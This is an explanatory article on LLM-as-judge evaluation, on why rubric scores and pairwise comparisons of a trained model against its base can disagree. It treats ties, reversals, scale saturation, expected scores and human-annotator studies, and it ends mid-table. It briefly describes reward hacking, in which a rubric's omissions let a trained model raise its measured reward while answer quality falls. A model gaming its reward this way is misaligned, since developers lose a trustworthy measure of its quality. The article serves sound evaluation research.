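# When a judge scores a trained model highly but prefers the base model in direct comparison

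## What absolute scores and pairwise judgements measure

Developers who train a language model further need to know whether its answers improved. Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers use a judge, which can be a person but is usually another language model instructed to evaluate answers. The judge can grade a single answer on its own, which gives an absolute score, or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, which gives a pairwise judgement. A trained model can get high absolute scores and still lose in direct comparison to its base model, the model as it was before that training.

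*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reported a case from medicine and science in which judges that graded against a rubric, a written list of criteria, preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the base model. The two methods can both be working correctly, because they measure different things, and some apparent disagreements come only from how people collect and average the results.

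### One prompt and two answers

A lawyer asks a chatbot for the best defence before trial for a client in New Hampshire. The client filmed a police officer who searched his house without a warrant, and the officer arrested him while he was filming in his own driveway. He is now under indictment for felony wiretapping because the video has sound.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) included this question in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks. Professionals in the field wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each task. Each criterion is a true-or-false statement about the answer, with a whole-number weight between −10 and +10. Points that an answer fails without get weights of +8 to +10, optional extras get +1 to +3, and faults get negative weights.

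The table below scores two invented answers on seven of the criteria for the wiretapping question. The positive weights are the original ones. The benchmark labels the penalised fault "critically detrimental", and −8 is the mildest penalty under that label.

| Criterion | Weight | Trained model's answer | Base model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the constitutional right to record police at work in public | +10 | yes | yes |
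| Recommends dismissal on First Amendment grounds | +10 | yes | no |
| Argues that an indictment is insufficient if it does not plead a knowing mental state | +9 | no | yes |
| Infers that a driveway is often open to public view | +7 | yes | no |
| Points out that the search may have been illegal | +6 | yes | no |
| Suggests approaching the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 | yes | no |
| Brings up stock pretrial motions and defences, such as the right to a speedy trial | −8 | yes | no |

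The judge goes through the criteria one at a time. The weighted rubric score is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if not. The positive weights add up to 45. The trained model's answer earns 10 + 10 + 7 + 6 + 3 and loses 8 for the stock motions, so its score is 28/45, or 0.62. The base model's answer earns 10 + 9, so its score is 19/45, or 0.42. A model's benchmark score is its average over all prompts.

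The denominator leaves out penalties because, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains, the best an answer can do about a fault is avoid it, which adds nothing to the sum. A perfect answer therefore scores exactly 1, and a bad enough one scores below zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which deals largely with clinical advice, cuts off each answer's score at 0 and 1, so two poor answers of unequal quality can both score zero. Mahmoud and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values and give credit for every fault avoided. Their formula would change the two scores above to 0.68 and 0.51. Replacing the first formula with theirs cannot change which answer ranks higher on a single prompt, since both scores rise and fall with the same weighted sum. It does change the size of the gap, and therefore how much the prompt affects the average.

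A judge can also use a rubric without adding up scores for each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on rubric scores, using either a weighted sum across criteria or a single rating from 1 to 10 that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. For comparison, they also had the judge rate answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They found that the single rating with the rubric worked best overall, while fixed weighted sums were easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. All three methods produce absolute scores, but a score such as 7 out of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

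A judge can be about as reliable as an expert at deciding whether a single criterion holds. On 101 *PRBench* tasks, Akyürek and colleagues compared the judge they chose, OpenAI's o4-mini, with two experts. They measured agreement in Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge averaged 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. This agreement doesn't show whether the criteria add up to a good answer. The trained model's answer to the lawyer misses the argument about the mental state, worth 9 points, and makes up the loss on other criteria. It could also be twice as long as necessary, or muddled in a place that no criterion covers, and still score 0.62.

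### Putting the answers side by side

In a pairwise judgement, the judge reads the prompt and both answers and names the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. The comparison is rubric-guided if the judge also sees the rubric, and rubric-free if it has only a general instruction to pick the better answer. A rubric-free judge might well choose the base model's answer to the lawyer's question, because it directly addresses the weakness in the indictment and doesn't list stock motions. A rubric-free judge decides for each pair how much such qualities count, so it can consider ones that nobody listed, but its reasons are harder to inspect.

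Language-model judges also tend to favour the answer in a particular position, either first or second. The usual remedy for this position bias is to run each pair twice with the order swapped. Papers differ in how they count a pair when the two verdicts disagree. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a tie, while *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) excludes it.

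How flipped verdicts are counted affects the win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer beats the other's. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. Suppose that over 100 prompts the trained model wins 30 pairs in both orders, the base model wins 25, and 45 verdicts flip with the order. If the 45 count as ties, the trained model's win rate is 52.5%. If they are excluded, it is 30 out of 55, or 54.5%. If someone reports only that the trained model won 30% of the time, readers will think it lost badly when it was narrowly ahead.

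Pairwise verdicts don't always fit on a scale. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that prefer answer x to y, y to z, and z to x. No three scores can match all three preferences, so at least one preference must disagree with the absolute scores, however careful the scoring.

The evidence does not establish either method as the standard for correcting the other. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between absolute scores and pairwise judgements in agreement with reference labels, partly because many judges gave every answer the same score, which turned all their pairs into ties. When the scores did vary, they could agree with the labels more than pairwise judgements did. For Qwen 2.5 72B judging coherence, the verdicts implied by its scores had a kappa of 0.353, compared with 0.245 for its pairwise judgements.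 Krumdick and colleagues found that pairwise grading agreed more with experts, but every pair in their test had one correct and one incorrect answer, which makes the choice fairly easy. They draw no conclusion about which method is better.

### Three situations with one description

A trained model can score highly and still lose to the base model in situations that have little in common. In some cases, nobody has scored the base model. For example, a team's trained model might average 8.6 out of 10 while the judge prefers the base model on most prompts. These results don't conflict, because the base model might have averaged 9.1 with the same judge and rubric. Until someone scores the base model, the 8.6 is not evidence of improvement.

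In other cases, the judge gave both models' answers a 9 when scoring them separately, then picked the base model's answer when it saw them together. This is a tie conflict, in which the separate scores are equal but direct comparison produces a winner. It happens easily under saturation, when scores crowd near the top of the scale and better and worse answers get the same grade. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. Separate scores from 0 to 100 left 59.8% of the pairs tied, while direct comparison left 3.9% tied, even though the judge could still choose a tie. A high score in this situation may be fair to the trained model, but it doesn't help distinguish that model from its base.

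A reversal is a pair in which the answer with the strictly higher absolute score loses the pairwise judgement. The wiretapping answers would be a reversal if the judge preferred the 0.42 answer to the 0.62 answer. The two methods contradict each other about which answer is better only in a reversal. *TrustJudge* treats this as a basic inconsistency of language-model judges, and its conflict ratio is the share of pairs on which a judge's scores and comparisons disagree. Establishing a reversal requires both scores and the verdict for the same two answers. Comparing freshly generated answers is not enough, because a model seldom writes the same long answer twice.

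### When the mean rises and the win rate falls below half

Even with both models scored and no reversal anywhere, the summary figures can point in opposite directions. Take ten prompts and a scale from 1 to 10. The base model scores 6 on every prompt. The trained model scores 9 on four of them and 5 on the other six, so it gains 3 points four times and loses 1 point six times:

$$\frac{4 \times 3 - 6 \times 1}{10} = 0.6$$

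Training raises the mean score from 6.0 to 6.6. If the judge then compares the two models' answers prompt by prompt, and always prefers the answer with the higher score, the trained model wins four comparisons and loses six, a win rate of 40% with no ties. It is therefore correct to report both that training raised the score and that the judge prefers the base model in direct comparison.

*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule: the mean favours the system with the positive average difference, while a count of wins follows the median of the paired differences, which is −1 in the example. The paper reanalysed 296 evaluations of systems for tasks such as translation and summarisation. In about 30% of them, the choice between mean, median and win-based ranking changed which system came out best. The scores came from older automatic metrics, many of which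 measure word overlap with a reference text, so the 30% does not carry over to language-model judges. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) did use such judges, and also found that the mean was not always the best way to combine single scores.

Peyrard and colleagues favour counting wins over comparing mean scores. They argue that anyone who trusts the mean in a case like the ten prompts must believe that the better system does worse on most of the test, and that anyone who believes this should fix the test. This seems too strong for a model trained to avoid rare, serious failures. If the four gains are on questions about drug doses that the base model got dangerously wrong, and the six losses are clumsy sentences, most people would want the trained model.

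Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, bases the choice between mean scores and win rates on what the judge does well. A mean score is informative only if a point on the scale keeps the same meaning across prompts and over time. Sood doubts that language-model judges meet this condition, because their scores can bunch near the top or drift, and the difference between 0.81 and 0.86 is hard to interpret. The win rate, which counts ties as one half, only requires the judge to rank the two responses correctly. A 65% win rate therefore keeps its meaning when the underlying scale shifts or shrinks. The win rate also helps with a decision developers often face, whether the new model beats the old one often enough to replace it.

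The win rate is less informative when magnitude matters. It does not distinguish a narrow win from a large one, and it does not show that a model clears a safety threshold, because a model can beat its predecessor on most prompts and still be unsafe. Cost-benefit calculations also need amounts. In the ten-prompt example, a reader who trusts the judge's scale therefore has reason to care about the 0.6, while one who thinks the judge can only rank answers should go by the 40%.

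Sood's data only partly support the argument. They come from a public sample in which the small model GPT-4.1-nano scored answers and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. Of 480 answers, 61% received a score of exactly 0.85, so the doubts about the scale look justified. The evidence that the judge compares answers well is weaker. Sood had no direct pairwise judgements and derived the comparisons from the same single scores. Among 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge tied 23 and ordered 22 of the other 26 correctly. But 18 of those 26 pairs compared a normal model with a deliberately unhelpful one, and the judge ordered all 18 correctly. It ordered only four of the remaining eight correctly, and comparisons between a trained model and its base are often more like those eight.

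If a team has scored both models on the same answers, checked ties and win counts, and still finds the base model ahead in direct comparison, several causes are possible. The improvement may be too small for any judge to detect reliably, or the scale may be too coarse to register a difference that the comparison picks up. The rubric's criteria or scale points may be ambiguous, or the rubric may omit something that matters to the quality of the answer. An omission does more harm when the rubric also supplies the training reward, because it allows reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. The judge may be noisy, or biased towards a position or a style. Or the developers may have trained for something the judge does not value, such as brevity when the judge prefers detail. These causes need different fixes, and separate tests are needed to distinguish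 them.

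## People who rate answers singly and then compare them

Scores and pairwise judgements also disagree when people do the judging. In an early demonstration, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported that the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs, both for people and for a language-model judge. In most of these disagreements, one method picked a winner and the other gave a tie. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs for people and 8.9% for the language model.

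### Where the 60% comes from

Bansal and colleagues gave about 5,200 instructions to Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples, and collected five answers to each. Judges rated single answers from 1 to 7. In a separate task, judges chose the better of two answers to the same instruction. The guidelines for both tasks mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, but left room for the judge's own opinion and gave no rubric for individual instructions. The researchers then converted the ratings into verdicts, with the higher-rated answer winning and equal ratings counting as a tie, and checked these verdicts against the direct comparisons.

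The analysis covers 42,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and 500 judged by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers averaged three workers' ratings of each answer and rounded the result to a whole number. For the workers' comparisons, they took the majority vote of three people.

In the table below, each row is a verdict from the ratings and each column is a verdict from direct comparison. The numbers are percentages of all pairs.

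| Ratings favour | GPT-3.5: equal | GPT-3.5: answer 1 | GPT-3.5: answer 2 | People: equal | People: answer 1 | People: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Answer 1 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Answer 2 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the methods agreed on 27.7 + 7.4 + 6.9 = 42.0% of pairs and disagreed on 58.0%. For people, they agreed on 40.6% and disagreed on 59.4%. The paper's introduction swaps these two disagreement figures. Tie conflicts account for 49.1 percentage points of GPT-3.5-Turbo's disagreement and 45.0 of the human disagreement.

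The design of the study produced many of the ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most answers 5 or 6, so 57.4% of its pairs tied on ratings. In the comparisons, its prompt allowed only two replies, one for each answer. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and recorded "equal" when the model's choice changed with the order, as it did for 47.1% of pairs. Such a change is weak evidence that the model found the answers equally good. People could choose "equal" but were told to do so sparingly. Rounding also created ties in their ratings, since averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5.

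The two methods often conflict even when ties are set aside. Both named a winner on 41.5% of the human pairs, and they named different winners on about a third of those. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they differed on 38% of the pairs where both named a winner. Two unrelated methods would differ on about half. Cohen's kappa is only 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo's half of the table and 0.11 for the human half. The 60% figure therefore exaggerates how often the methods contradict each other, but the low rate of reversals makes them look more consistent than they were.

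### Different methods or different people

Bansal and colleagues had 13 workers rate answers and a different 13 compare them. A reversal in the human data could therefore come from differences in taste between the two groups, even if the method had no effect.

To measure how much people disagree when they use the same method, the researchers compared a fourth person's pairwise choices with the majority vote of the other three and found 62.7% agreement. That figure gives half credit whenever only one side says "equal", while the 40.6% agreement between methods gives none. With half credit for these tie conflicts, agreement between the methods rises to 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. By that measure, the group that rated and the group that compared agreed about as well as one person agreed with the majority of three others doing the same task.

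The two figures are still not perfectly matched. The 63.1% compares two panels of three people, and a panel should give steadier verdicts than a single person, so changing the method may have had some effect of its own. The human data can't show how large that effect was. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, which rules out a difference between annotators, but its sensitivity to order adds a lot of noise to its comparisons.

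Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both methods on the same material. The 720 dialogues, each with two possible replies, came from a dataset that Anthropic released for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Thirty-three people taking a graduate computer science course rated single replies from 1 to 5. They also chose between the two replies, or said that neither was better, at a different time and with the items reshuffled. Two people judged each item.

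The next table compares Dsouza and Kovatchev's results with the human results from Bansal and colleagues. Dsouza and Kovatchev report two agreement rates, one strict and one that accepts a tie on either side. Their tie conflicts and reversals in the table are calculated from these rates by subtraction.

| What differs between the two verdicts | Same verdict | Tie conflict | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
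| Method and people (Bansal and colleagues) | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% |
| Method only (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| People only, both comparing (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| People only, both rating (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 54% | 32% | 14% |

In this study, two people comparing the same replies disagreed more often than one person did with themselves after switching from rating to comparing. The two people disagreed on about 19% of items, while people who switched methods contradicted themselves on about 12%.

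Agreement between methods was also much higher here than in the Mechanical Turk data. Dsouza and Kovatchev report a weighted kappa of 0.50, which penalises a reversal more than a tie conflict. A similar calculation on the human results from Bansal and colleagues gives about 0.2. Using separate groups of people probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also used different answers, scales and ways of combining judgements.

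Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and preferences may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. They found that the items on which two people disagreed strongly were mostly different under the two methods. This fits their conclusion, but random error would also produce strong disagreements on different items each time. A better test would have the same people rate the same replies twice. If they contradicted their own ratings on, say, 8% of pairs, the change of method could explain only a small part of the 12%.

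### What people weighed

Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain their decisions on 50 instructions. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling. The question had to contain 15 to 30 words, mention PersonX and PersonY once each, and have PersonX as the answer. Neither of Alpaca's two responses contained a blank. The first was a question about which of the two was better at peeling oranges, with a note that PersonX was the expert. The second was a short story in which PersonY begs for some juice, followed by a question about who was peeling the orange and the answer.

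The people who rated each attempt on its own checked it against the instructions. The story broke most of the rules and got a 2, while the shorter attempt got a 4 for following some of them. Of the three people who compared the attempts, two chose the story. One of them said it had managed to make a riddle and found the other attempt "kind of boring in comparison".

A plausible explanation is that people who see only one answer have little to judge it by except the instructions. When they compare two answers that both break the rules, those failures distinguish the answers less, and they may choose the one that is more interesting to read. The same could happen with a rubric if its criteria cover what the instructions require but not what makes one flawed answer preferable to another.

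A second example looks more like chance. The instruction asked for a question about how often an event happens, based on a sentence about Dayak warriors driving Chinese forces out of Bau, in Sarawak. Three people rated one question 6, 7 and 5, and three rated the other 7, 6 and 7. The lower-rated question then won the direct comparison by two votes to one. The annotators who compared the questions pointed out differences that the raters had barely mentioned, such as whether the wording revealed the answer, but a single changed vote would have removed the reversal.

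The explanations don't reveal a general rule about what each method favours. In the orange example, people who compared the answers liked the denser one, while people who rated them penalised it. The paper's abstract gives the opposite example, in which people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy in direct comparison. Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons here too, so personal taste could explain either pattern. Length seems to have mattered little, since preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words.

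The two answers were also closer in quality when the methods disagreed. People's ratings of them differed by 1.58 points on average where both methods named the same winner, and by 1.28 points in reversals. Unequal whole-number ratings differ by at least 1, so at least 72% of the reversals involved a one-point lead. People also split their votes more when the methods disagreed.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that when two answers are close, the verdict depends on which quality a person favours, such as accuracy or coherence. That is reasonable, but ordinary error would have the same effect, because a small mistake in either rating or comparing close answers is enough to change which one wins.

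The researchers also showed people both answers and asked them to rate each on the same 1 to 7 scale. The verdicts from these side-by-side ratings disagreed with those from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate as before, so the inconsistency doesn't depend on asking people to name a winner. Bansal and colleagues think that people attend to different qualities when they can see a second answer. Here too, researchers would need to repeat the separate ratings to find out how much of the 58% is noise.

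### The same model with two different gains

In a second experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that disagreements on individual pairs did not average out over many prompts. Such disagreements would matter less to a developer if they did. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements to train two reward models, which predict how highly a judge would score an answer. One was trained on the ratings and the other on the pairwise choices. Alpaca then generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest for each instruction. Alpaca did not change, so any improvement came from the selection.

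People judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and ties counted as half a win. In pairwise judgements, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer had a win rate of 33.9%. Selecting answers with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using the one trained on pairwise choices raised it to 45.1%. The researchers also calculated win rates from separate ratings of the two models' answers. The table shows the gain over plain Alpaca in percentage points.

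| How people evaluated the answers | Selection trained on ratings | Selection trained on pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judgements | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Separate ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

A developer who ran only the pairwise evaluation would conclude that training on pairwise choices doubled the gain, while one who collected only ratings would see no reason to prefer either kind of training data.

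Bansal and colleagues interpret this as showing that each evaluation method favours the selection trained on the same kind of judgement. The human results support only half of that claim. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of about four points from sampling error alone, so the 0.7-point advantage for rating-based selection means very little. A variant with a different reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator provides better evidence. Selection trained on ratings led by 47.7% to 42.0% when that evaluator gave ratings, and trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared answers.

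People did the evaluation in the main experiment but had no part in training the reward models, so one judge's preferences can't account for the larger gain under pairwise judgement. The researchers also converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same objective. Under each evaluation method, the matching kind of data still gave better results, which suggests that the difference came from the judgements themselves.

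In another variant, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on 5,000 selected answers. The two fine-tuned versions gained 5.1 and 6.4 points over the original when GPT-3.5-Turbo compared answers in pairs, and 2.1 and 1.1 points when it rated them singly.

Every win rate was measured against DaVinci-003, and none of these models did worse than plain Alpaca under either method. The experiment therefore shows that the evaluation method can change the size of a gain, but it contains no case of a trained model scoring higher than its base and losing to it. The method could also change which side won, as it did on a set of 80 instructions. There, the selection trained on pairwise choices beat DaVinci-003 with a win rate of 54.3% in pairwise judgements, but lost with 38.1% when the win rate came from ratings.

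### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Neither of these studies had an independent measure of which answer was better, so neither shows which method is more accurate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to supply one by deliberately producing legal documents of different quality. It also used detailed rubrics, which is closer to how developers now score models.

The researchers took 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks resemble work at a large commercial law firm, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting questions for jury selection. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. For every task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level requested for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness,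 clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience assessed the documents. On one task, a lawyer scored three documents, one from each level, with the rubric. On the next, the lawyer saw three documents in pairs and chose the better of each pair without a rubric. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

The main result uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts the three levels in the intended order, −1 when it reverses them, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across the tasks, pairwise choices averaged 0.908 and rubric scores averaged 0.150. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgement against 4.74 for a rubric score. GPT-5.4 judged the same material and also did better by comparing, although its correlation was only 0.421.

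These correlations make individual pairwise choices look more accurate than they were. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang of Stanford Law School reported that lawyers' individual comparisons picked the document with the higher intended quality 67% of the time, while individual rubric scores put the two documents in the right order 54% of the time. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If 17 independent judgements are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 63% if each is right 54% of the time. Pooling many judgements therefore makes a moderate advantage look like the difference between near-perfect and near-random performance.

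Differences between annotators are unlikely to explain the gap, because the same lawyers supplied both kinds of judgement and alternated between methods over a random order of tasks. But no lawyer used both methods on the same task, so the study can't show how often a lawyer's rubric scores contradicted that lawyer's choice.

The definition of quality is a bigger concern. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. The researchers also checked the levels with GPT-5.4, which preferred excellent documents to good ones in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good ones to intermediate ones in 67. But that check used pairwise judgements without the task's rubric. It may have favoured the kinds of differences people notice when they compare documents, and it doesn't show that the documents differed on the points in the rubrics. If all three levels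 covered the required legal points equally well, even a perfect rubric scorer would have given them similar scores.

*JudgmentBench* acknowledges that its prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real document might be thorough but unclear, and that a rubric could be more useful for such trade-offs. It also acknowledges that the prompts may have left stylistic traces that lawyers picked up without assessing the legal content. Compared with their base models, trained models often improve on some qualities, get worse on others and change in style, so the size of the advantage in this study may not carry over to them.

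The rubrics may also have been weak. Lawyers who scored the same document agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.442 over 206 overlapping scores. When an audience member suggested this, Yang replied that Harvey's experts had developed the rubrics with care, but that answering fully would require comparing them with the best possible rubrics. Saturation is a less likely cause, because the lawyers' scores covered the full range.

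The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to compare two documents than to grade one, and that experienced lawyers may recognise qualities that are hard to write down. If unwritten expertise were the main reason, comparison should help senior lawyers most. The paper reports a more consistent advantage among them, but Yang said in his talk that this apparent effect of seniority probably came from how many judgements each lawyer had made, and that the advantage was much more similar across seniority levels when measured by single judgements. This makes the ease of comparison a somewhat better explanation, although the study can't settle the question.

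### Experts who use the scale differently

A study of paintings shows one way grading can be harder. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts rated qualities such as composition and brush technique from 1 to 5, then compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly say that Bansal and colleagues also used the same annotators for both methods.

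The experts agreed more when they compared answers directly than when they rated them singly. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among several rankings to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Zhao and colleagues also converted the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. All five experts gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, and on 28.7% when the verdicts came from their ratings.

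This may be partly because the experts used the scale very differently, even though they all had reference paintings for its levels. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%, depending on the expert. An expert who avoids 1s and 5s gives many paintings the same rating, but can still say which of two paintings is better.

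The study did not test the two methods under equal conditions. The experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they began to compare them. They also spent about 108 hours comparing and only 7 hours rating. Familiarity and extra effort could both have increased their agreement in the comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev had annotators rate each reply and compare each pair once, and found almost no difference in agreement, with kappas of 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for verdicts derived from ratings.

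Zhao and colleagues still used the ratings because comparisons put the paintings in order but could not show whether the best of them deserved a 3 or a 5. They set the scale using paintings that the experts had rated consistently, and took most of the order from the comparisons.

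## Scores that are too coarse or too high to separate two answers

Language-model judges produce many tie conflicts because they give most answers high grades, and a five-point scale has few grades to begin with. Developers can get a finer score from the same judge, which removes some of these conflicts. The share removed roughly indicates how many come from coarse scoring.

### How often scores and comparisons conflict

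*TrustJudge* has the most direct measurements. Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the scores of two answers, and let $C$ be 1 if the judge prefers x in direct comparison, −1 if it prefers y, and 0 if it declares a tie. The pair is inconsistent when

$$(S_x > S_y \text{ and } C \le 0)\ \text{ or }\ (S_x < S_y \text{ and } C \ge 0)\ \text{ or }\ (S_x = S_y \text{ and } C \neq 0)$$

The conflict ratio is the share of pairs that meet this condition. It counts both reversals and tie conflicts, whichever method produced the tie, so a conflict ratio of 23% doesn't mean that 23% of pairs were reversals. The paper's abstract describes the inconsistency as lower-rated answers beating higher-rated ones, which would cover only reversals, but it gives no separate figure for them.

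The researchers took 80 questions from MT-Bench and 500 from ArenaHard, two common sets of test prompts for chatbots. They collected answers from models ranging from GPT-4o down to Alpaca-13B, an early, much weaker system, and built 10,800 pairs of answers. Each judge scored single answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. If a judge's verdict flipped when the order changed, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

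The table gives the conflict ratio in percent under four scoring methods. An expected score is the average of all the grades the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities.

| Judge | Five-point score | Expected score, five points | 100-point score | Expected score, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 | 26.10 | 24.54 | 23.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 | 17.08 | 17.94 | 14.89 |
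| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 25.50 | 24.01 | 22.60 |

The two middle columns appear to be separate changes, since the full method in the last column does better than either. The paper's text gives the five-point rates as 39.73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27.5% for GPT-4o, but its tables consistently show the figures above.

For Llama-3.1-70B, either change alone removes about a quarter of the conflicts, and both together remove 36%. For the other two judges, both together remove about 20%. These rates come from a test set that the researchers balanced so that scores were spread evenly over the whole scale. A trained model and its base usually produce answers much closer in quality, so a developer might see almost only 4s and 5s. Ties would then be more common than in this test.

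### From the most likely score to the expected score

Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each number on the scale. Most evaluations keep only the number the model writes, which is either the most likely one or a random draw from the probabilities. The expected score uses them all:

$$E[S] = \sum_s s \cdot p(s)$$

Suppose the judge is scoring one answer from a trained model and one from its base, with these probabilities:

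| Score | Trained model's answer | Base model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 |

The most likely score is 5 for the trained model's answer and 4 for the base model's, so the trained model wins. The expected scores are

$$5(0.40) + 4(0.30) + 3(0.30) = 4.10 \quad\text{and}\quad 5(0.45) + 4(0.55) = 4.45$$

and now the base model wins. If the judge prefers the base model in direct comparison, the five-point scores make this pair a reversal, while the expected scores agree with the comparison. The trained model's 5 was real, but it left out a 30% chance of a 3.

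If grades were sampled at random instead of taking the most likely one, the base model's answer would score higher in 43.5% of runs, the trained model's would score higher in 22%, and the two would tie in the rest. A developer who samples one score per answer can therefore get any of the three results from the same judge.

The formula that *TrustJudge* prints for the expected score distorts it by applying a softmax, a function that exponentiates its inputs and rescales them to add up to 1, to numbers that are already probabilities. A grade with probability 0 then gets a weight of $e^0 = 1$, and a grade with probability 1 gets only $e^1 \approx 2.72$. In the example, the scores would become 3.22 and 3.30, which keeps their order but shrinks the gap from 0.35 to 0.08. In other cases the order changes. An answer certain to get a 4 would score 3.26, while one with a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45%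 chance of a 3 would score 3.23, despite its higher average of 4.1. The distortion is worse on a 100-point scale, where an answer certain to get 90 would score about 51, and one certain to get 50 would score about 50.5.

This is probably unintended. The paper's text describes converting the probabilities to logits, the unnormalised values that a softmax normally takes, before applying the function. If those logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, the softmax returns the original probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 over the valid grades. The derivations in the appendix also use the plain average, so it is a better basis for implementing the method than the printed formula.

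An expected score still loses information. An answer that is certain to get a 4 and one that is equally likely to get a 5 or a 3 both average 4.0, although a developer worried about failures would prefer the first. The appendix proves that two sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score but different expected scores. The average can therefore break some ties, but the proof doesn't establish that it favours the better answer.

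In the paper, expected scores made the judges clearly more consistent but only slightly more accurate. The researchers compared expected and ordinary scores with human-checked scores and counted which came closer. On the five-point scale, the expected score was closer in 50.3% of cases with GPT-4o as the judge, 51.8% with Llama-3.1-70B and 45.4% with the small Llama-3.2-3B. On the 100-point scale, it was closer in between 51.9% and 55.6% of cases.

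### Judges that stay near the top of the scale

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how much of the scale judges use. They took 5,000 prompts from a public training dataset, each with one answer GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected, and had 12 judge models rate every answer ten times. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers nearly always got high ratings, often above 8. Some judges rated even the rejected answers between 7 and 8 on average. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

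Repeated ratings of the same answer also varied. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. When nearly all ratings fall within two or three points of each other, a one-point difference between repeated ratings can easily change which answer scores higher.

A wider scale reduces ties. The researchers reported how often each judge rated the preferred answer strictly higher, and how often it rated that answer at least as high. The difference between the two is the tie rate. The next table uses this rate to show what happened to the ties when the scale went from five points to ten. All figures are percentages of pairs, and the last two columns are net changes.

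| Judge | Ties, 1–5 | Ties, 1–10 | More pairs ordered like GPT-4 | More pairs ordered the other way |
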